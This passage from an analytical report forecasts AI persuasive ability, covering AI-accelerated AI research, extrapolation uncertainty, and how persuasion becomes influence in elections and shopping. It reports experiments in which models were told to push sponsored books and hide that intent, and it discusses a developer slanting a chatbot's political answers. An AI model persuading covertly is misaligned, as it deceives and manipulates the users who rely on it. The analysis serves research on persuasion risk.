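A shortage of participants limits how many messages an agent can test. Measuring a message's effect with a precision of 1 percentage point takes about 1,700 people, so comparing 20 versions would take about 34,000 conversations. The agent could accept less precision and drop only the worst versions, but a longer time horizon wouldn't supply more participants. Few people rate their opinions from 0 to 100 outside a survey, so the agent would have to rely on replies, clicks or donations. These can diverge from changes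 of opinion, as signatures did in the petition experiments, so an agent that learns from clicks may get better at winning them without getting better at changing minds. Difficulty getting people's attention would also limit the agent.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All of these trends could accelerate if AI models help to build their successors, because each better model would make the next one arrive sooner. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks studying unpublished models, internal data and staff interviews at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of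 1.3 to 3 times.

On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. It also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

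Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". METR cautions that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

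There are other explanations for the figures. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without enlarging its training runs any faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, although he thinks it is real and dangerous.

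OpenAI's figures suggest a speed-up much smaller than a doubling. According to iXBT, OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, which is 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the whole frontier. OpenAI's researchers also said that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one doubted that human judgement about which ideas to pursue would stay ahead for long. AI seems likely to speed up progress somewhat, but the evidence for a doubling comes from one company and is mostly secret.

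Even if the pace of research really doubled, persuasion would improve less than twice as fast. If training compute is not growing any faster, its contribution stays at about 1.1 pp a year, and only the gains from better methods speed up. Suppose new methods add another 1 pp a year. Doubling the pace of research then raises the total from 2.1 to 3.1 pp a year, an increase of about half. If new methods bring only one-off gains, faster research mostly makes those gains arrive earlier.

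Experiments on people would also slow the research. Suppose that a project to train a more persuasive model takes six months, with three for programming and analysis and three for recruiting participants and running conversations. If AI doubled the speed of the programming and analysis, the project would take four and a half months. If AI did that work instantly, the project would still take three. Simulated listeners could remove most of the remaining delay if training a model to persuade them also makes it more persuasive to people. Forecasters would therefore learn more about how quickly AI persuasion could advance from a test of whether this works than from another update to METR's doubling time.

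## How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Extrapolating from the 2026 experiments gives a persuasive effect of about 14 to 28 percentage points for frontier models in late 2028. Most of that range comes from differing assumptions about how progress will continue, and little from sampling error. The experiments so far can't show which assumptions are right.

### Three projections from one starting point

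AI had an average effect of 13.9 percentage points in the first two experiments of 2026. The table extends that figure under three assumptions, as an illustration rather than a forecast.

| Assumption | Effect after one year (pp) | Effect after three years (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Effects level off | 13.9 (gain near zero) | 13.9 (gain near zero) |
| Gains from compute alone | 15.0 (+1.1) | 17.2 (+3.3) |
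| Compute plus a 3.5 pp gain from better methods every year | 18.5 (+4.6) | 27.7 (+13.8) |

The levelling-off forecast assumes that models are already close to a limit, either in how far listeners can be persuaded or in what a short text conversation can do. The compute projection assumes that the pooled slope applies to the models companies release and that compute keeps growing fivefold a year. In the fastest projection, 10.5 pp of the 13.8 pp increase comes from assuming that a single observed gain, the jump between two versions of GPT-4o, happens three more times. If developers made only one more such gain, the effect after three years would be 20.7 pp.

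Adding the gains from larger models to those from better post-training is a further assumption. If both work by supplying more claims, and each extra claim adds less than the one before, the combined gain will be smaller than the sum. The gains could also reinforce each other. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the information prompt helped GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-4o more than the earlier GPT-4o.

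The fastest projection would require a model in 2028 to move the average listener by 27.7 percentage points. That is more than the 26.5 points by which the most persuasive combination of methods in 2025 moved people who initially disagreed, even though the average includes people who already agree and have little room to move.

The starting point is also earlier than it looks. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments. A typical conversation therefore took place around November 2025, so the one-year projection is for November 2026.

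Researchers could check that projection now by repeating the test on the same issues with the latest models. With 1,000 people in each group, the result would be precise enough to distinguish 18.5 percentage points from 13.9, but not 15.0 from 13.9.

### Sampling error in people and issues

The first two experiments of 2026 included 6,489 conversations with unrestricted AI and 1,547 in the control group. If ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points around what the first rating predicts, as in the earlier examples, the standard error of the effect is √(15²/6,489 + 15²/1,547), or 0.42 pp. The 95% interval is then about 13.9 ± 0.8 pp. The small control group accounts for four-fifths of the variance, so adding more conversations with AI would hardly narrow the interval.

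The slope has sampling error too. Over three years, its interval gives gains of 2.2 to 4.5 pp, about 1.1 pp either side of the central figure. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(0.8² + 1.1²), or 1.4 pp. The three-year compute projection is then 17.2 pp, with a range of 15.8 to 18.6 pp.

That range covers the choice of people but not the choice of issues. In their 2024 study of single messages, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average effect varied between issues with a standard deviation of 2.3 pp. An average over ten randomly chosen issues would have a standard error of 2.3 ÷ √10, or 0.7 pp. When the forecast is about different issues, this adds another 1.4 pp either side, bringing the total to about 2 pp either side.

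The debaters chose the ten issues of 2026 rather than drawing them at random, so a forecast for an ordinary set of issues should probably start below 13.9 pp. But even with both kinds of sampling error included, the compute projection spans only about 4 pp, while the three projections in the table differ by almost 14 pp.

### The shape of the curve

The compute projection assumes that persuasion keeps rising in a straight line as compute grows on a logarithmic scale. A curve that levels off can fit the same measurements almost equally well. For the uniformly trained models of the 2025 study, with x as the base-10 logarithm of training compute in units of 10²¹ operations, the two could be:

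straight line: effect = 0.43 + 1.83x

levelling curve: effect = 15 − 15.8 × 0.82ˣ

The straight line is fitted to those models. The levelling curve is hypothetical. It assumes that there is a ceiling of 15 percentage points and that each tenfold increase in compute closes 18 per cent of the remaining distance to it.

| Training compute | Measured effect (pp) | Straight line (pp) | Levelling curve (pp) |
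|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Same as Grok-3 | – | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Three years of growth beyond Grok-3 | – | 14.6 | 11.6 |
| Six years of growth beyond Grok-3 | – | 18.5 | 12.8 |

Between the smallest and largest of these models, the line and the curve differ by at most 0.4 pp, which is less than the line's error for the smallest model. Beyond that range, the gap widens to 3 pp after three years of growth from Grok-3's compute and almost 6 pp after six.

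Hackenburg and colleagues kept the straight line because a flexible curve did not predict results left out of the fit significantly better. But with at most 17 models, this test would probably miss a slight bend, and it can't show whether the line holds at amounts of compute that no model in the sample had used.

A larger uniformly trained model would be more informative. At ten times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the line predicts 10.6 percentage points and the curve predicts 9.8. Distinguishing between these predictions would require several thousand participants and a developer willing to release a pre-trained model of that size.

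### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

One argument for a ceiling on AI persuasion is that, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits on how persuadable people are. Sceptics of superhuman persuasion add that history has no clear example of a human who could persuade almost anyone. Famous politicians usually rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and hypnosis seems to depend on people wanting to go along with it.

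People who already agree also have little room to move. Suppose a conversation closes 30 per cent of the gap between a person's agreement rating and the maximum of 100. Someone who starts at 20 moves by 24 points, someone at 50 by 15, and someone at 80 by only 6. If a better model closes 40 per cent, the person at 20 moves a further 8 points and the person at 80 only 2. Most of the remaining gains would have to come from opponents, some of whom may refuse to move at all.

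An experiment by Atamer, Pinto and colleagues at the University of Michigan suggests that people can discount a chatbot that disagrees with them. According to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, 482 US adults chose what to do in a hypothetical dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then read an AI response. They became more confident in their choice when the AI agreed, but not significantly less confident when it challenged them. This is weak evidence of a ceiling on AI persuasion, because the AI was not holding a persuasive conversation and the dilemmas had no right answer that facts could support.

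The first published estimate of a ceiling has held up only for single written messages. In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues put the limit for these messages at about 12 pp and warned that models trained to persuade might exceed it. The 2025 study's comparisons of messages with conversation imply an effect of about 7 pp for messages by both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had about 5.5 times the training compute. The two figures come from different experiments, but they are consistent with single messages having stopped improving. Conversations, however, averaged 13.9 pp in 2026, which is above the limit estimated for messages two years earlier.

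Any ceiling that researchers find in today's experiments might not hold in other settings, because those experiments have tested only short text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from friends can be unusually effective and that nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would compound. If people come to treat a chatbot as a familiar adviser, experiments with strangers could understate its influence on them.

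But there is little evidence that other formats would raise the ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues cite large recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. In the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repetition reduced the model's lead over humans.

How far the extrapolation can be trusted depends heavily on what limits persuasion. Longer or repeated conversations would increase persuasion if the limit is how many claims people can read in 14 minutes, but not if people stop listening once a conclusion threatens something they care about. An experiment that gave the same participants several conversations on one issue over a few weeks would help separate these explanations.

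### Sudden changes in method

A smooth trend can miss a jump even over a short period. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 pp. Adding the gain expected from compute would have given a forecast of 9.3 pp for the March 2025 version, less than eight months later. The measured effect was 11.8 pp, so the forecast would have been 2.4 pp too low.

Such jumps also happen in other skills. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated company networks. A later saved version of the model was the first to complete both of AISI's simulations. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release. A persuasion forecast based on launch dates can therefore miss progress between launches.

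### Models that testers have not pushed hard enough

A model may be able to do more than a test shows, because the result depends on the prompt, tools and time it was given. AISI limits each task in its main cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. It allows up to 100 million in its network simulations, and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. GPT-5.5 solved one of the longest tasks on every attempt, but only after AISI removed the token limit.

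The choice of prompt can affect the results of persuasion experiments as much as the number of tokens affects the results of cyber tests. The three opinion experiments of 2026 gave every model the information prompt. This prompt had worked best on the models of early 2025, but it made GPT-5 much less persuasive than a plain instruction did. If some of the newer models respond to it as GPT-5 did, the 13.9 pp figure understates how persuasive they could have been.

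That figure is also an average over several models, and Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did better than the others. A campaign could choose the best model, so a forecast of the most persuasive system available should start higher than a forecast for a typical one.

Under-testing affects the trend as well as the starting point. Progress will seem to slow if researchers keep using an old prompt that suits each new model less well, and it will seem to speed up if they find a better prompt and use it only on the newest models.

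### Who takes part

Both large studies relied on volunteers from a survey website, and many of those in the 2026 experiments took part more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over humans held in people's first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. It was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 percentage points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). These checks make it less likely that an unusual group of participants produced the result, but people who would never volunteer might still respond differently.

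Suppose one person in five would agree to such a conversation, and the others would respond half as strongly if persuaded to take part. An effect of 13.9 pp among volunteers would then be about 8.3 pp in the whole population, and the yearly gain from compute would shrink from 1.1 to about 0.7 pp. If the others' response were instead 7 pp lower for every model, the forecast's starting point would still be too high, but its yearly gain would be right.

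### The delay between testing and publication

Developers often release new models while researchers are still analysing and writing up their results. The table compares the newest models in each study with models released by the time its results were published.

| Study and fieldwork | Newest models tested | Publication | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, December 2024 to May 2025 | GPT-4o (March 2025 version), GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | Preprint, July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 |
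| | | Journal, December 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 2026 study, October 2025 to May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 | Preprint, June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview |
| | | Revised version, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |

The 2026 study also tested Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so at least half of the conversations behind the 13.9 pp figure probably used older models.

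The error caused by publication delay depends on how fast persuasion is improving. Seven months passed between the end of fieldwork for the 2025 study and its publication in *Science*. In that time, frontier models would have gained about 0.6 pp at a rate of 1.1 pp a year, or 2.7 pp at 4.6 pp a year. A forecaster can correct for part of this error by counting from the date of the conversations instead of the date of publication, but the correction requires an assumption about the rate.

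### How earlier AI forecasts have fared

AISI's estimates for cyber tasks show how quickly a fitted trend can become outdated. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of 2.8 to 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

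AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that check covered only the data already collected, and the next two models did not fit the pattern. AISI had described its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. It also said that its longest tasks were too few, and too easy for these models, to show whether a faster trend had begun.

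The institute then built harder tests. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that both OpenAI models solved the hardest one in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The simulated network had no planted weakness, but it had no human defenders either, and the researchers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the test had been expected to remain unsolved until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

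Forecasters have underestimated progress on general benchmarks too. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, about future AI results. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and specialists gave 24.6 per cent. Both groups had relied on the pace of progress before 2022. However, one unexpected advance in language models could have raised all four scores, so the benchmarks are not independent tests of forecasting skill.

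Expected dates have also moved later at times, including the date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The event hasn't happened yet, so a later date doesn't prove the earlier one wrong, but they can't both be the best estimate. A forecaster therefore can't correct for past errors just by assuming that everything will arrive sooner.

The cyber record is more useful for judging how uncertain a persuasion forecast should be than for predicting whether it will be too high or too low. AISI had tested a series of models on similar tasks and still had to nearly halve its estimate of the doubling time within three months. Persuasion researchers have two large studies that used different issues, prompts and models, so their estimate of the yearly gain could easily change by as much.

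### Forecasts of persuasion itself

There appears to be no published forecast of how large AI's persuasive effect will be, in percentage points, on a given date. The closest are conditional estimates, such as the 2025 study's predicted gain for a model with ten times the compute, which do not include a date for when such a model will exist.

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025) asked whether OpenAI would report by the end of that year that a model had scored "High" or above for persuasion before any safeguards. In February 2025, ten forecasters put the chance at 41 per cent. A different group, answering the same question on Metaculus, put it at 15 per cent. No such rating appeared, but OpenAI had stopped scoring persuasion under its safety framework that April. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive its models were, or of which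 group had judged their abilities better.

Informal predictions disagree even about which superhuman abilities will come first. Altman expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *slightly super persuasion will do* guesses that superhuman ability in mathematics and programming will come long before superhuman persuasion, because evolution favoured persuasive people far more strongly than mathematicians, so human persuaders may already be close to the best possible. The commenter doubts this guess, because models already write good legal arguments and persuasive forum posts. AI's win over champion debaters is another reason to doubt it for text conversations, although that win depended on writing faster and at greater length than people can.

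## From persuasive ability to actual influence

Even a correct forecast of AI's persuasive effect would cover only people who are already talking with a model.

### Influence as a product

A simple way to estimate influence on an election or a market is to multiply four factors:

influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a country has 10 million voters and a campaign texts 1 million of them a month before a referendum. One in a hundred recipients talks to the campaign's chatbot, the persuasive effect is 10 pp, and 40 per cent of it remains on polling day. The average effect across the whole electorate is then 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 10 pp × 0.4 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.004 pp.

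| Change | Average shift in the electorate (pp) |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.004 |
| Effect per conversation doubles to 20 pp | 0.008 |
| Texts go to all 10 million voters | 0.04 |
| Texts go to everyone and one in ten engages | 0.4 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, but some factors have much more room to grow. The effect can rise at most fivefold, to a ceiling of 50 percentage points. The lasting share can rise 2.5-fold, from 40 to 100 per cent. The share who engage could in principle rise a hundredfold.

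The factors may also affect one another. The first people to answer a campaign's text are probably the most interested in politics, so texting ten times as many people may produce fewer than ten times as many conversations. An opposing campaign can also run a chatbot, and the effects of the two may partly cancel out. If a conversation with AI replaces one with a human canvasser, only the difference between their effects counts as added influence.

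### How quickly the effect fades

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants one month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

Other studies with similar delays report roughly comparable figures. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Measured by the average of three questions, 57 per cent of the chatbot's effect and 56 per cent of the video's remained after five weeks. On one of those questions, scored as support or no support, the effect fell from about 13 to 5 percentage points, leaving 38 per cent. The estimate therefore depends on how researchers score the answers as well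 as on how much people forget.

The 2026 study has a much longer follow-up. A total of 2,782 people from its three opinion experiments rated the same issues again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Immediate effect (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 [0.4, 3.3] |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 [−1.1, 1.9] |

In a follow-up that Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered, AI kept 14 per cent of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5 per cent. AI's lead shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points (interval 0.5 to 2.4), but it remained when the researchers adjusted for people who did not return. They also gave participants in the charity experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave away.

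The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60 per cent disappeared every month, an effect of 12.9 pp would fall to 12.9 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.001 pp, after ten months. The measured effect was 1.9 pp, and even the bottom of its interval is well above 0.001 pp. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies and models.

A campaign that can hold only one conversation with each voter would therefore do best to hold it in the last few weeks before the vote. If 40 per cent of a 12.9 pp effect remains after a month, a conversation four weeks before the vote still has an effect of about 5 pp on polling day. A conversation ten months before has an effect of about 2 pp.

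How much repeated conversations persuade someone depends on whether their effects add up. Suppose someone talks with a chatbot about the same issue every month, each conversation has an effect of 10 pp, and 40 per cent of any accumulated effect remains a month later. If the effects add up fully, the total settles at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 pp just after each conversation and 6.7 pp just before the next. If each conversation only restores the original effect, the total returns to 10 pp after each conversation and falls to 4 pp before the next.

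Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question, because none of their experiments tested it. It matters most for assistants that people use every day. A lasting effect of 2 pp is small for a campaign that speaks to a voter once, but could become large if dozens of conversations each added a little. Repetition could also work against the persuader, as it did in the quiz experiment.

### Getting people into the conversation

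Simon calls persuasiveness "the 'easy' part". He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an established view is harder still. Participants in experiments have already agreed to take part, and researchers pay them to stay. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that the 14-minute conversations in their experiments would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. They also cite work by their team member Ben Tappin, which found that digital messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

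One reply is that chatbots already have people's attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. They cite studies in which such conversations shifted political views, including one where the chatbots had no instructions to persuade.

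However, that audience belongs to the companies that run the chatbots. A campaign still has to buy adverts or send texts to reach people, while a developer could influence its existing users by changing which positions its model will argue for. Suppose 50 million adults in a country use a chatbot each week and one in 50 asks it about an election, making 1 million political conversations a week. If the chatbot were slanted enough to have an effect of only 2 pp, its total influence (conversations multiplied by effect size) would be 2 million points. A campaign that held 10,000 conversations with an effect of 10 pp would have a total of 100,000 points, one-twentieth as much.

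Attention therefore limits outsiders much more than it limits developers or anyone who gains control of a popular chatbot. Those who control a chatbot still face other limits, because users choose the subject, many never ask about politics, and journalists and researchers have many chances to notice a slant that affects millions of conversations.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated what attention costs. They first ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign adverts. They then calculated the cost of gaining one extra supporter:

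cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ lasting effect of one exposure

For adverts, the researchers assumed a price of $50 per thousand YouTube views, or 5 cents per view, based on what campaign professionals said they had paid in 2024. In the survey, the lasting effect was about 5 percentage points. But participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, so the effect in ordinary life should be smaller. Twelve academics and campaign professionals estimated it at between 1 and 60 per cent of the survey effect, with a median of 14 per cent. The researchers used the lowest estimate, 1 per cent, which gives a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points and a cost of $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter.

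For chatbots, they paid to recruit people in three ways and assumed that each conversation kept the full lasting effect of 5 pp.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Adverts on Meta's platforms offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid survey website | $2.39 | $48 |

The later journal version gives a range of $48 to $75, according to Simon. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, less than 2 per cent of the total for unpaid recruits. Cheaper models would therefore hardly lower the cost of persuading a voter, because almost all of that cost comes from finding people willing to talk.

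The comparison with adverts depends on assuming that the chatbot keeps 100 per cent of its survey effect and the advert only 1 per cent. If adverts kept 14 per cent, the experts' median, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. Adverts become cheaper than the cheapest chatbot method once they keep more than about 2 per cent of their survey effect.

Some difference between the two assumptions is reasonable, since a person who answers a chatbot is paying attention and someone waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their figure of 100 per cent may be too high, and they found that conversations with people recruited through Meta differed from those with paid survey participants. If the chatbot's effect were half as large outside the survey, its cost would double to between $96 and $148. The published figures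 are better read as a favourable case for chatbots than as evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

Reaching enough people was also difficult. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering payment, 73 (0.9 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. On the researchers' assumptions, showing that advert to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would yield about 57,000 votes, and recruiting all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 American users would yield 5,500.

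Newer models have increased the effect of each conversation in this calculation, but they don't make more people reply to the advert. In the August 2025 experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 pp, compared with 13.5 pp for a short video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 pp for chatbots and 5.9 pp for an advert, although the advert's figure came from the earlier study. If the lasting effect has grown in proportion to the immediate one, from 13 to 20 pp, the cost falls from $48–$74 to $31–$47.

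### Experiments before real elections

Most persuasion experiments concern policies, but *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested preferences between candidates before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, described in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect was about 10 points. It may have been smaller in the US because most Americans already had firm opinions of both candidates.

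Bailey and Torres note that the American effect was about four times the average effect of adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* advises caution about this comparison because the adverts were tested in other experiments with different participants. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, think political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

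The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched, and about one in 25 in the US. But he cautioned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes" (AFP report in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard).

Some of these switches would disappear before polling day. Rand said that in the US, about a third of the effect remained after a month. If the same share of vote switches lasts, the rate would fall from one in 25 to about one in 75. Some of those people won't vote, and others will hear the opposing campaign's reply.

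Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real political environments (Nature Asia, 2025). The warning could bias the result either way, by putting some people on their guard or by leading others to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

### Chatbots in real campaigns

Campaigns now use the same kind of conversation outside experiments. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Deseret News (2026) reports that the conversations took place in less than three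 weeks. The software came from Convos, whose chatbots draw on campaign material such as a candidate's website and past remarks.

Similar systems were in use before the US midterms of November 2026. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) reports that a person usually sends the first text and AI takes over when the voter replies. One company, Convos, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July, it had signed up about half that number. Another company, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

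In both cases, about one text in a hundred led to a conversation, close to the 0.9 per cent that Chen and colleagues found with their paid Meta advert. The companies' figures come from people with a product or cause to promote, and a reply may be only a single question or complaint. Vector Political said that 10 to 20 per cent of people who reply exchange ten or more texts.

Taylor's easy win is not evidence that the chatbot helped. If the 10,000 conversations had the effect seen in the American election experiment, about 400 people, or 0.04% of those who received a text, would have switched their stated vote.

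An ordinary trial would be unlikely to detect such a small effect. Suppose the group had texted a random half of the 1.1 million voters. Even if researchers could see how every person voted, which the secret ballot prevents, the 95% interval for the difference between the two halves would extend about 0.19 pp either side of the estimate, five times the expected effect. A similar midterm trial that found no effect would therefore provide little evidence about whether the chatbot works.

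A better trial would randomise only the people who reply. Half could talk to the persuasive assistant and half to one that gives neutral information about where to vote. With 5,000 people in each group, an effect of 4 percentage points on stated vote would have a confidence interval of about 2 to 6 points. The organisers would still have to ask people how they voted, and keep them answering until after the election.

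*BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) shows that a randomised test around a real vote is practical. The study randomly assigned Californian voters to use either a chatbot or a traditional digital voter guide in the weeks around the November 2024 referendums. The chatbot improved people's ability to answer in-depth questions about the measures. It was meant to inform voters rather than persuade them, so the result does not show how persuasive a campaign's chatbot would be.

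Campaigns may find it hard to raise the reply rate. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that advises Democrats on technology, told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. If more campaigns use chatbots to text the same people, the share of people who reply could fall.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not make it less persuasive once the conversation has begun. Chen and colleagues had the same model introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and it was equally persuasive in both cases. But everyone in that experiment had agreed to take part, so it can't show how many voters who would answer a text from a person would ignore one from a chatbot.

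### Shopping and advice

A shopping assistant avoids much of this problem because the customer starts the conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites surveys in which 30 to 45 per cent of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

In one experiment, researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive afterwards. Software randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, and others talked with one of five frontier models.

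| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | – |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | – |
| Chat, model told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | – |
| Same, with the model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% |

Moving the books into a chat made little difference, so the increase came mostly from what the model said about them. Labels lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. A model that hid its intent was less persuasive but harder to notice.

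The effect looks very large compared with effects on political opinions, but the decision was much easier to change. A shopper who wants a good novel may be happy with any of several, and loses nothing by choosing the sponsored one. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 instead of the book, about two-thirds took the money, and persuasion did not reliably change that share. They interpret this as evidence that people valued the promoted books as much as others valued their own choices. The result also means the model changed which book people picked without reliably making them more willing to give up $1 for it.

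The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three conditions with active persuasion, compared with 1.2 points for search. Most people who had chosen a promoted book still kept it after learning why the assistant had recommended it.

Commercial persuasion has two advantages over a political campaign in turning persuasive ability into influence. Nearly everyone who uses the assistant engages with it, and the effect only has to last until the purchase. About 39 more shoppers in every 100 chose a sponsored book with the persuasive model than with search, while about one in 100 voters who receive a campaign text replies to it.

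Advice on health, money or voting falls between these cases. People ask for it, so the assistant has their attention, but the decision may come weeks later and matter more to them than the choice of a novel. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them and form something like a relationship with them. A company may also influence the advice without paying the developer. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) suggests that people will increasingly write online material so that AI models include it in their answers, much as websites already compete for places in search results.

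### Which factors could change in months

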